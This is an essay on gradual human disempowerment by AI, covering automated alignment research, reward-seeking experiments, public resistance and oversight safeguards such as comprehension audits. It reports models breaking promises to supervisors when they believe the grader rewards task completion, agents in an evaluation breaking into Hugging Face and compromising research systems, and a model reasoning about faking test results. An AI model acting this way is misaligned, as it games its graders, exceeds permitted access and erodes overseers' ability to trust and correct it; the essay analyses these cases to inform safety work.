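Even with aligned advisers, people could lose control through competition, but only if keeping people in charge remained a real handicap, the competition was harsh enough to eliminate those who accepted that handicap, and the competitors could not make an enforceable agreement. Military rivals might well meet all three conditions, but battery laboratories probably would not, since they have patents, loyal customers and a government that can enforce contracts between them.

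### Aligned to whom?

The minister's AI adviser follows first the policies of the company that trained it, then the ministry's instructions, then the requests of whichever official is using it. The public influences it only through these three. A social media company's AI is well aligned with the company if it honestly and skilfully gets teenagers to spend another hour a day on the site.

If a government's AI systems obey whoever holds office, a president gains a civil service that never objects, leaks or resigns. If they serve the state as an institution, no particular person can redirect them, and ministers may end up approving whatever the systems propose. A government could instead require its systems to obey the law and let courts and the legislature correct them. That seems better than either, but many movements that won more people the vote broke the law, and an adviser that never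 helps anyone do so would be of limited use to people whose government had stopped listening to them.

The critics ask why the people at the top would let anyone build systems they could not redirect. One answer is that they already have less freedom than they appear to. A chief executive who stops pursuing growth may lose her job, so she does roughly what the company's position requires and usually believes in it. She might sincerely tell the AI to serve the company, even if this left her with nothing to decide.

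This would disempower people in general only if even the leaders could not change what the systems were pursuing. If they could, a small group would still be in control. The difference matters for choosing a remedy, but the minister's constituents would have lost their influence either way. The constituents might keep their influence if they had AI representatives about as capable as those of the institutions they deal with. A tenant with one cheap AI adviser would still be at a disadvantage against a landlord with a thousand expensive ones. Even if her life improved, she would suffer the relative disempowerment described earlier.

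### Advisers that shape what people want

A minister who has read AI briefings for ten years gets her idea of a good trade policy largely from them. The AI adviser does what she wants, but it has also helped to shape her goals. If its training rewarded it for her approval, it could get more reward by steering her towards aims that are easy to satisfy. It could do this without lying, by choosing what to mention first and which successes to dwell on.

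Teachers, newspapers and friends also change what people want, so an AI's influence can't be objectionable just because it does the same. It matters whether people encounter other influences that pull in different directions, and whether they would still endorse their views if they knew how they had come to hold them.

Defenders of aligned AI have a reasonable reply to the first of these. There is probably a limit to how engaging a speech or film can be, so if 1% of AI-generated material argued for keeping people in charge, it might be nearly as engaging as the rest, and people who found it more appealing could choose it. People would also own the systems that produced the other 99%. But human ownership has not stopped companies from producing clickbait.

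The worry about preferences is justified if advisers mostly influence their clients rather than the reverse, and if the available advisers are too similar to correct one another. Park found that models from competing companies made the same choices in business dilemmas, which gives some support to the second condition. The first would take years to test, and most studies of AI advice so far have lasted about an hour.

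An adviser aligned in a stronger sense would warn the minister that her views had shifted, show her the best case against its own framing and aim at what she would want after careful thought. If every AI system were aligned with everyone this way, the handover would be safe almost by definition. Much of the disagreement between Kulveit and colleagues and their critics comes from using "aligned" to mean different things, from "does what its developer approves of" to this much more demanding standard. Nobody yet knows how to build a system that meets it, and the companies expect AI to help find out.

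### Handing over alignment research

The published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give AI a growing role, as Cotra told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also emphasises automated alignment research in his account of how people might solve the alignment problem, summarised in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025).

The argument for this is mainly about time. There may be a short period, perhaps a year or two, when AI systems can do valuable safety research but can't yet escape human control. If human researchers would need 20 years to make the next generation safe and a company will build it in one, the researchers will have finished only 5% of the work by then. Only AI labour could grow fast enough to do the rest in time. Cotra and others therefore propose directing a large share of AI labour to safety during this period, instead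 of using nearly all of it to make AI more capable. These systems would not have to be superhuman, and people can more easily check a system that is about as capable as they are. The Claude agents that beat two human researchers on a supervision problem show that AI can already do some of this work when people supply the measure of success.

Other parts of safety research have no obvious measure of success. Researchers can't release a thousand dangerous systems to see how often a safety method fails. Cotra describes the resulting dilemma, in which people slow progress if they check everything but give the AI systems the power to take over if they stop checking. Competition makes it as tempting to remove the reviewers of safety research as to remove any other bottleneck.

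The plan is also partly circular. People would rely on one generation of AI to certify the next, but that certification is only as reliable as the AI that made it. If people could thoroughly verify the first generation without help, they might not need it to verify the second.

The plan could still work, because people can build accurate things from less accurate ones. Nineteenth-century engineers made very flat metal plates by comparing three rough ones in pairs and scraping off the high spots. Two plates can fit each other when one bulges and the other is hollow, but three can fit in every pairing only if all of them are flat. The method depends on each plate exposing the errors of the others. AI systems with similar training may share blind spots, so a useful third check would have to come from a different source, such as a person or a very different kind of system.

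Small risks also add up over several generations. The table assumes ten handovers and shows the chance that every system is aligned.

| Chance that a handover goes wrong | Chance that all ten go well |
|---|---|
| 10% every time | 35% |
| 1% every time | 90% |
| 10% the first time, then half as much each time | 81% |

The last row is the hopeful case, in which each aligned system makes the next handover safer. Most of the danger then lies in the first one or two handovers, which are also the easiest for people to check. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. But a company that expects the hopeful case has good reason to spend heavily on the first handover, even if a rival gets ahead.

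### The goal or the grade

The first handover depends on whether current training produces systems that pursue what their developers intended. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's work, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. A model could learn to do what its developers want, or it could become a "reward-seeker", which works out what the grader rewards and does that. The two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

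A model can seek reward without cheating. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that considers faking a test result, reasons that the graders would probably catch it, and does the work properly. That reason for behaving well disappears when nobody competent is checking. A reward-seeker might therefore serve the director perfectly while her chemists could still judge its proposals, and worse after they had gone.

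In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking by changing what models believed about their grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, started with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in training. They trained one copy further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The contrast mattered because a model that learned only what the grader liked might assume that everyone else liked it too.

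The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to its supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Believes the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

The 9% result is as worrying as the 87% result, because the late model's honesty seems to have depended on the grader as much as its dishonesty did. In the 9% version, OpenAI's leadership was the party that wanted the task finished, and the model usually kept its promise anyway.

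The researchers found a similar trend in style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while their choices between the other parties (users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law) changed much less. As a basic check on the method, the researchers trained three other models to please a known party, and on short programming tasks the method identified the right party each time.

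These versions of o3 had no safety training, and nearly all the tests involved code. The results don't show that models on sale behave this way, or that an AI advising a minister would tell her what scores well. The effect may not be universal either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after similar training, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 may have had too little of this training, or the effect may depend on details that differ between companies.

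*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), by researchers at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make traits like these more common. The researchers tested it on a range of models and training methods. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward.

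To see why this might happen, suppose a model gets 1,000 practice attempts. If they are all at one task, it has 1,000 chances to learn that task's tricks. If they are spread evenly over 100 tasks, it has only ten chances to learn the tricks of each. But it still has 1,000 chances to learn the habit of working out what the grader will reward, because that habit is useful in every task. Developers vary training partly to stop models from learning narrow tricks, but doing so could encourage this broader one.

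The same reasoning applies to good habits that help everywhere, such as checking one's work, so it does not show that reward-seeking must win. Neither paper shows that safety training fails to remove reward-seeking or that a reward-seeker would try to gain power. Højmark and colleagues do argue that reward-seeking may be hard to remove, because a model that correctly predicts what the safety graders want will get full marks. If companies gave such a model alignment research to do, it would produce whatever evidence convinced its reviewers, which is fine only if they are hard to fool.

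Meinke, a co-author of both papers, thinks reward-seeking has already caused harm outside tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Meinke argues that training had surely never rewarded that break-in, so the agents must have done it in pursuit of a high score. METR's investigation found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, which is consistent with this explanation. But agents that had learned never to give up on a task might have done something similar.

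Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, draws a different lesson from the same incident. He suggests that the part of a model that talks to people, and apologises when things go wrong, may not direct the part that does the work. He compares it to Friedrich-Werner von der Schulenburg, the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who passed on Berlin's reassurances, probably believed them, and learned of the invasion only hours before it began. Yudkowsky formed this hypothesis mainly by using two models. The critics' main point is that people can keep power by asking AI systems what will happen. If Yudkowsky is right, that point is weaker, because the systems could answer sincerely and still be wrong about what they themselves would do.

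### Would it be a loss?

Suppose the companies solve all these problems, and AI systems run research and government so well that people are healthier, richer and safer than ever. Some would call that a success even though people no longer influence the direction of research or government.

The welfare argument for the handover is easy to underrate. About 60 million people die each year. If handing over medical research completely would prevent even 1% of those deaths, keeping people in charge for one more year would result in about 600,000 preventable deaths. It seems hard to ask a patient to die of a curable disease so that other people can feel they are shaping history. Most people would also give up little influence, because they have almost none over national policy now and even less over the direction of science.

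The case for self-government starts from the idea that people can be harmed even if they lose no health or wealth. Courts do not appoint a guardian for a competent adult just because the guardian would manage her money better. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill imagined a despot of superhuman ability who ran everything well for a passive people. He objected that people with nothing to decide would stop developing their ability to think and act.

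People also change their minds about what is good, often by arguing over decisions and living with the results. A system perfectly aligned with the majority view in Britain in 1850 would have kept women from voting. A better system would allow for moral progress, but somebody would have to judge whether a change in its values was progress. People might judge this poorly after generations of leaving decisions to AI.

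Much of this should also worry someone who cares only about welfare. If no one is left who can correct a system, any mistake in its goals may be permanent. Mowshowitz thinks planning for a good future that people do not control would be possible but extremely hard. He thinks the chances are far worse if people lose control without meaning to.

A society can also delegate a great deal and still govern itself. In 1997 the British government gave the Bank of England the power to set interest rates. The delegation was informed, because ministers knew what they were giving up, and revocable, because Parliament can repeal the law. Ministers also still set the inflation target. It would have been closer to abdication if ministers had not understood what they were handing over, or if nobody outside the Bank could still run monetary policy. The director's contract with the AI company might let her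 take the work back even though her laboratory could no longer do it.

An informed choice to hand over power can still be an abdication. If everyone alive voted, after careful debate, to hand government over to AI permanently, they would also be deciding for people not yet born. Someone who values only welfare could support that vote if she were almost certain that the systems were aligned and would stay so. A person who values self-government would still vote against it, but might happily delegate the same work if the next generation could change the terms.

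## Would people notice and take the work back?

The next generation can change the terms on which work was handed to AI only if it notices what it has lost, wants it back and can still do the work. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would manage this in time. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks they underestimate how strongly people would resist. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to adapt and stay in charge.

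### Fighting back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback loops that make things worse. Suppose the battery laboratory replaces its junior chemists with AI. In the usual story, the laboratory saves money, its rivals copy it, and chemists everywhere lose influence. Jedlička asks what the chemists do next. They might strike, or vote for a party that promises to protect their jobs, and either could slow the next replacement.

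The chemists wouldn't need an accurate picture of what was happening. A sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, Jedlička thinks that whether the public blames AI for a round of layoffs matters more than whether AI caused it. People may resist, and perhaps prevent, a loss that they only expect, which partly answers the worry that gradual disempowerment is too slow for anyone to notice. Jedlička calls the point at which the expectation of very powerful AI changes society enough to redirect the technology a "social singularity".

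His historical examples only partly support his argument. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, but he admits that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. American screenwriters did better in 2023. After a strike of nearly five months, the studios agreed not to make them use AI and not to let its output reduce a writer's pay or credit. The strike worked because the studios still needed writers. Workers whom AI had already replaced would have had much less bargaining power.

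Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, while the Chinese Communist Party can directly control how companies deploy AI. The global, permanent loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear would require all these systems to fail, each in its own way. Divergence could also preserve knowledge. If one country kept training chemists to work without AI, others could later hire them as teachers.

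Some people would campaign against taking the work back, since many will depend on AI for income or even companionship. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o and got the company to restore it for paying customers within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) relates the campaign to earlier research on social media, which found that users are more likely to protest together when a company makes a decision without consulting them and its platform is hard to leave.

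Jedlička thinks current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the people it was aimed at. He also accepts that people could lose power gradually for a long time before unrest interrupted the process. If he is right, a smooth loss of control is less likely, but a society could still lose control after open conflict.

### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity, so they do not mean "normal" as an insult. Some readers took the word to mean mundane or predictable, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) corrected them in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

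A new AI method affects the world only after a company has turned it into a product and other organisations have changed how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. The need for safety slows adoption further. One tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. People can also adopt a technology without using it much. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for at most 3.5% of working hours.

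Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI, just as factory workers went from making things by hand to running machines. People would specify tasks, monitor systems and audit the results. They would not approve every action, because a person who has to do that either starts approving without checking or loses to a less careful competitor. People will always be tempted to let AI do whole jobs, but Narayanan and Kapoor predict that the resulting safety problems will be "a natural check against ceding too much control".

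Self-driving cars are the best example for those who expect failures to check the careless use of AI. Cruise put its cars on the road more aggressively than its rival Waymo, had a worse safety record and lost its licence. General Motors then stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, while Waymo became the leader. But everybody can see a car crash, and the company responsible usually suffers the consequences. If a laboratory's AI systems overlook the best electrolyte, no one is hurt and the director never finds out, so the check is much weaker for mistakes of this kind.

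In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still argue that human and organisational change will set the pace, although they expect AI to keep improving quickly. Their view fits medicine, where an AI-discovered drug still needs years of trials, but it fits AI research badly. In January 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used AI agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at public prices. Few of the usual obstacles to adoption applied, because the work was already on computers and the users were helping to build the tool.

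The 2025 essay also predicted that AI would far surpass people at few real-world intellectual tasks. Mathematics now looks like one of them. The essay's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events has held up better, since the best systems have roughly matched top forecasters without clearly beating them.

Kapoor and colleagues now ask whether simulations and better regulation could shorten drug testing, so that patients benefit sooner. That seems right, but slow testing also gives people time to notice a mistake, so their reassurance depends partly on delays they reasonably want to reduce. They also say that institutions need serious reform and that society should become more resilient, so they are not relying on delay alone.

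### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues would reply that people resist with money, votes and ideas, and that AI could weaken all three at once. Suppose AI takes most of the paid work in chemistry and the government taxes AI companies to support the chemists. The chemists can pay their rent, but their political position is weaker because they now depend on the government, which depends on the companies for revenue. Regulating AI-generated media to protect citizens can also weaken their political position, because it gives the government power over what they read.

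Culture may be the hardest part to defend. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people can, in principle, recognise the loss of a job or a vote, but that a change in their values may feel like wanting something else. This is a little too pessimistic, since people often complain about cultural change and many remember what came before. The argument is more convincing for a new chemist who has only ever worked on questions suggested by AI, because she might think those questions are simply what chemistry is about.

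Institutions could also remove the means of objecting. According to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), organisations that see human judgment as slow and expensive will have good reason to cut it. If a funding agency let AI score grant applications and then closed its appeals panel to save money, applicants might still be angry but would have nowhere to appeal.

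Voters can also change the rules of an economy, as they did when they won limits on working hours, and workers can change a contract by striking. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the economy, culture and the state can influence one another for good as well as for ill. Whether people would use this influence in time depends partly on how quickly those who are discontented can reach a decision.

### Opposition in 2026

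Many people have noticed. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 American adults in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and 8% said too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. These results count against any version of gradual disempowerment in which nobody sees it coming.

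However, the poll was about AI in general, so it is weak evidence of whether people care who chooses a laboratory's experiments. Respondents also had no obvious way to act on their view, because 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. Ten percent had used or planned to use AI to decide whom to vote for.

Opposition to delegation succeeds if people take back some of the work or, like the screenwriters, keep the AI but win better terms. Most of the opposition in 2026 has not yet achieved either.

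The most ambitious attempt is a lawsuit. On 12 November, four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). In its announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), the plaintiff Public Citizen presents the case as an attempt to stop advanced AI. The complaint lists recursive self-improvement among five practices it calls unlawful under California's unfair competition law. This is the part most relevant to delegation, because a judge who agreed might force the companies to give some research back to people. But Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) noted the next day that no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

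Elections may matter more. Democrats won back control of Congress in November and have stressed the need to regulate AI, which Congress had not yet done. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears it would give China an advantage. It is too early to know what the new Congress will pass or whether it will address delegation.

Some of the strongest opposition comes from inside the companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) counts that month's alarm as one of a series, in which safety fears have taken over public debate about once a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause. Also in September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at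 full speed for much longer. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier (The Next Web, *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*).

By late November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*. Some thought training should stop, while others thought the problems were fixable. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Keeping them internal might protect the public from some dangers, but the companies could still use them for research, and outsiders would find it even harder to see what people had delegated to them.

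Earlier campaigns suggest that public opposition often delays a technology and sometimes changes it. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) gives two examples: Green Dam, filtering software that the Chinese government wanted on new computers in 2009, and Microsoft's Recall, which regularly saves images of the user's screen. Public anger postponed both, and both later returned in modified forms. Microsoft made Recall off by default, so users had to choose to turn it on.

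### When somebody did stop

OpenAI showed in the summer that a leading AI company can stop some of its work. On 20 July, it shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Most of the computing power used for similar training of its Astra models between 20 July and 6 August went to testing the new safety and security measures.

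On 7 August, OpenAI found early signs that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities and limited work on the model to more secure systems. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation for other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI says this increase offset about 85% of the decline.

These figures imply that the Astra models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the workloads OpenAI analysed. If the total started at 100 units, Astra's use fell from about 25 to 10 and all other use rose from about 75 to 88, so the total fell by only about 2%.

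The August restriction moved work off a risky model, as OpenAI intended, but did little to reduce the total amount of training. Other companies would probably see the same result, because chips are expensive and earn nothing when idle. OpenAI itself concludes that computing power will shift to other uses unless somebody plans for it.

Neither measure seems to have reduced delegation for long, since by mid-August OpenAI's agents were working about three times as many hours as its researchers. The company had paused training some new AI systems, but its researchers kept handing work to existing ones.

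A government can take an AI system away from everyone who uses it, quickly and without waiting for a new law. The US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June, and the models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

That is a real power to stop, but a few officials hold it. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan had warned in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, against "extraordinary" interventions, which tend to restrict companies over harms that have not happened yet and to bypass normal government processes. They also doubted that such restrictions could contain AI for long, because adversaries can match the leading models within months.

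The withdrawal lasted 19 days, which is too short to show whether customers could manage without AI. If the battery laboratory had been using one of the models, the director could have switched to another company's model or waited. She would have learned more by asking her chemists to run the programme themselves for those 19 days. A government order to switch off a model would not give chemists the skills to do the work themselves.

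### What makes a handover hard to undo

People can recover lost expertise, but it may take years. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons had forgotten how to make a material for one of its warheads. The agency had kept few records when it made the material in the 1980s, and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. It had a large budget and knew exactly what it had lost, but it learned to make the material again only after years of delay.

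A shortage of trainees is harder to notice. In a hypothetical field of 300 specialists, training takes 10 years and the career that follows lasts 30. Ten people qualify and ten retire each year. The field stops admitting trainees because AI does the junior work, then starts admitting them again 15 years later.

| Year | What happens | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The field stops admitting trainees | 300 |
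| 10 | The last trainees qualify | 300 |
| 15 | The field starts admitting ten trainees a year again | 250 |
| 25 | The first of the new trainees qualify | 150 |
| 40 | The last specialists from before the gap retire | 150 |
| 55 | The field is back to its old size | 300 |

For the first ten years, the number of specialists does not change. The field acts when it has lost only a sixth of them, but still goes on to lose half. These numbers are invented. A determined field could do better by admitting more trainees, persuading people to delay retirement or using AI to teach. But the remaining specialists would have to find time to train people, and they may have lost some skill if they had stopped doing the work.

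Mathematics may be near the start of such a decline. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* reports an autumn survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions, about 70% of whom thought their chances of staying in the field had recently fallen. Almost all the respondents answered before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts on 6 October, so the share might be higher now.

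The survey's figure might also be too high, because it reached an average of fewer than five people per institution, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. If they were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be about 44%. People who said their chances had fallen also may not leave, and some may have meant that they expected fewer jobs, not that they wanted to go. But even 44% would be a lot for a field that needs these people to explain and check what AI produces.

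Some systems may also become too large for people to take over. If engineers use AI to write code eight times as fast as before, they would need eight years to write one year's worth of that code themselves. They could go back to the version from a year earlier, but they would lose everything that depends on the newer code. After five years, the old version might no longer work with anything else. People could avoid some of this by building systems in parts that they can replace separately, though that takes effort at a time when the AI is working well and the precaution seems unnecessary.

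As AI improves, taking work back means giving up more output. A laboratory whose AI makes it twice as productive would lose half its output by returning to human work, and one whose AI makes it ten times as productive would lose 90%. If rivals kept using AI, the laboratory could also lose its funding. Taking work back may therefore be easiest early on, when there is the least evidence that anybody needs to.

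People may not take the work back even if they have the skill and nobody is competing with them for money. For years, volunteers have rebuilt the source code of old video games from the finished programs, a slow puzzle that could occupy a team for years. AI agents are good at it because they can check their work automatically against the original game, as TechSpot explains in *Decompilation on Steroids*. On 15 October 2026, the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work, according to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...*

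Any of the volunteers could have kept doing the work by hand, and some may still do so. But part of the appeal was doing something difficult together that nobody had done before, and one volunteer could not bring that back by ignoring AI. AI also made the games' code readable much sooner. Similar tools might one day help people understand other software that only AI can maintain, provided someone wants to read its code.

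## Which safeguards could keep human direction real?

Kulveit and colleagues sort possible remedies for gradual disempowerment into four kinds: measuring how much influence people are losing, limiting what AI systems may do, strengthening people's influence, and finding ways to keep whole economies and governments serving human interests. They admit that nobody has a convincing picture of what the fourth would look like. They also expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value people forgo under a limit, the more they gain by getting around it.

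A safeguard can also stay in place long after it has stopped having any effect. At the battery laboratory, nothing goes ahead without the director's signature, but signing is already a formality. A new safeguard could become another formality, or it could disappear because laboratories without it outcompete those that keep it.

### Measuring who decides

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, of which the most useful here is a survey of how AI contributes to high-stakes decisions. Each time a company launched a large training run, divided computing power between teams or released a model, the decision-makers would fill in a form. They would tick whether AI had generated the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo, made a recommendation that they adopted largely unchanged, or raised a risk that changed the decision. They would also rate how crucial the AI had been and describe any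 checks on its work.

The director would have to tick the first four boxes. Her board would learn more about who chose the electrolyte programme from those answers than from the share of the laboratory's code that AI wrote.

The form takes a few minutes, and a company could add it to its existing approvals. But people have some reason to understate how much they relied on AI, and they may not know how much they did. If a junior colleague used AI to draw up the options, the executive who chose among them could honestly leave the first box empty.

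Chan and colleagues also suggest using software to record how researchers divide their time between tasks such as designing experiments, instructing AI and reviewing its output. If AI produced most of a laboratory's results and the staff spent 3% of their hours reviewing them, the laboratory would probably have a large oversight gap, regardless of its policies. The software would have to monitor people's screens, which many would resent, and it couldn't tell whether someone was reading a page or just had it open. If managers set a target for reviewing time, staff would often meet it by leaving pages open unread.

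Companies could also publish lists of what their AI systems may do without approval. This would be fairly easy because they already have to set those permissions. But managers may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them, so comparing the lists with the survey would help show where formal and real authority differ.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish some related figures, such as how often people intervene in an agent's work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that none of these figures measures whether staff understand the work, and that neither company has said what value would make it impose limits. Some company safety policies contain thresholds for automated research, but they concern speed or usefulness. Chan and colleagues describe Anthropic's threshold as AI that compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. A company could reach that threshold while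 its staff still understood all of its research, or its staff could lose track of the research well before then.

Any threshold for human involvement would be somewhat arbitrary. Suppose a regulator ruled that AI could generate the options in no more than half of a company's high-stakes decisions. The company could classify small decisions as high-stakes, and the half with AI-generated options might include all the decisions that mattered. Bodkin and colleagues quote an AI researcher who complained that red lines become less relevant to the danger as they become more concrete.

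Most of the metrics would also be slow to reveal a problem, and some would barely change if people handed over only the choice of projects to AI. Companies and regulators would do better to use the metrics to decide where to investigate than to decide when to stop.

Metrics don't slow anyone down, so companies should mostly be able to keep using them under competition. The main obstacle is secrecy, since a record of high-stakes decisions would reveal a company's strategy. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Companies would still be reporting on themselves, so someone independent would need to check a sample.

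### Comprehension audits

A company can avoid some of the difficulty of interpreting metrics by questioning its researchers directly. Bodkin and colleagues designed comprehension audits for the leading AI companies, and the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. Auditors, preferably from outside, spend months inside the company and choose pieces of work to examine, such as an experiment or a change to how a model learns. They pick some at random and others because the work is important or the metrics look worrying. They prepare without telling the people responsible.
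2. The people responsible get short notice of a meeting, which might last up to 90 minutes. They may use AI to find and display files, but they have to answer the questions themselves.
3. At least one of them must thoroughly understand each important part of the design, how the software behaves and why the team made the choices it did. Good familiarity is enough for the findings and their analysis. Nobody has to explain the inner workings of a neural network beyond what the field as a whole understands.
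4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. They judge what the team understood when it approved the work and disregard what it has learned since.
5. After a failure, the company stops development of that work and any release that depends on it, including for internal use, until the team can show that it understands. Repeated failures can cost a department its right to release anything and force it to withdraw earlier releases.
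6. The team can appeal to a review board, which might be a regulator. The restrictions stay in force in the meantime.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a fictional case that Claude drafted and they edited. In it, a team of five runs software that tries many ways of adjusting a model, scores each version and passes the best one to other teams. AI agents wrote about 70% of the code. The auditors choose the software because its code has tripled in size while reviewers' comments per line have fallen.

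The team leader describes the design well and can justify combining three scores into one. An auditor then asks what happens to a run that stops early. The leader says the software leaves it out. A colleague checks the code and finds that it fills in any missing score with the median of the completed runs.

The following numbers are invented, and the combined score is a simple average.

| Run | Accuracy | Older abilities still work | Safety | Combined |
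|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 74 | 84 | 76 | 78 |
| C | 72 | 88 | 74 | 78 |
| D (stopped early) | 80 | 88 (filled in) | 76 (filled in) | 81.3 |

People had reviewed every change to the software's code, and all the automatic tests had passed, but the software would still pass run D to the other teams although nobody had tested run D for safety. The leader does not know whether the software has done anything like this before, so the team fails. The team must find out, correct the fault and pass a follow-up before the software can send out another model.

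In a second fictional case, an engineer gets a strange test result, runs the test again and reports only the second run. She admits that she can't justify leaving out the first. She passes the audit, with advice to be more rigorous, because she knows what she did and recognises its weakness. Failing her would encourage people to hide their mistakes. But passing her means that a laboratory could pass every audit while doing poor research. The director's chemists might also pass by explaining the electrolyte programme perfectly, even if none of them knew about the programmes the AI systems had dropped, unless the auditors asked about those.

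The proposed pilot would take little staff time. Two full-time auditors would do 22 audits in three months, using about 1,000 hours of their time and 150 hours of the company's, or around 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit. These figures exclude the work of training the auditors and giving them access. The halts would be a much greater burden, since a failed audit in the week before a release might make a company lose its lead.

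No company has tried these audits, and Bodkin and colleagues call their grading criteria immature. If a pilot found no gaps in understanding, nobody could tell whether the staff understood everything or the audit was too easy. Few organisations have the expertise to run the audits, and those that do depend on AI companies for access, so they might grade leniently in order to be invited back.

Teams might memorise answers, or auditors might let an AI do their preparation. The short notice and follow-up questions would make memorising harder, and rotating the auditors would help too. The prospect of an audit might also make people more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more thoroughly.

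A company that halted work after failing an audit would fall behind one that had no audits, so Bodkin and colleagues want governments to make audits compulsory eventually, once companies have tested them. Auditors would need the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised such access to outside evaluators, but neither has promised to let anyone test what its staff understand.

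### Which tasks can people hand over?

An audit comes after people have delegated the work. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, propose a test that scientists could apply beforehand. They assume that AI is more accurate and less biased than people at the core tasks of science, so their argument doesn't depend on its current mistakes. Scientists could delegate a task if it met two conditions:

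- The scientific community can still explain, defend and contest the resulting claims independently, and keeps the skills to do so.
- Accountable people still judge which questions matter and what the findings mean.

Suppose a mathematician has written a proof and asks an AI system to translate it into Lean and check it. The task passes because she already understands the argument, can defend it in a seminar and decides what to do with the theorem.

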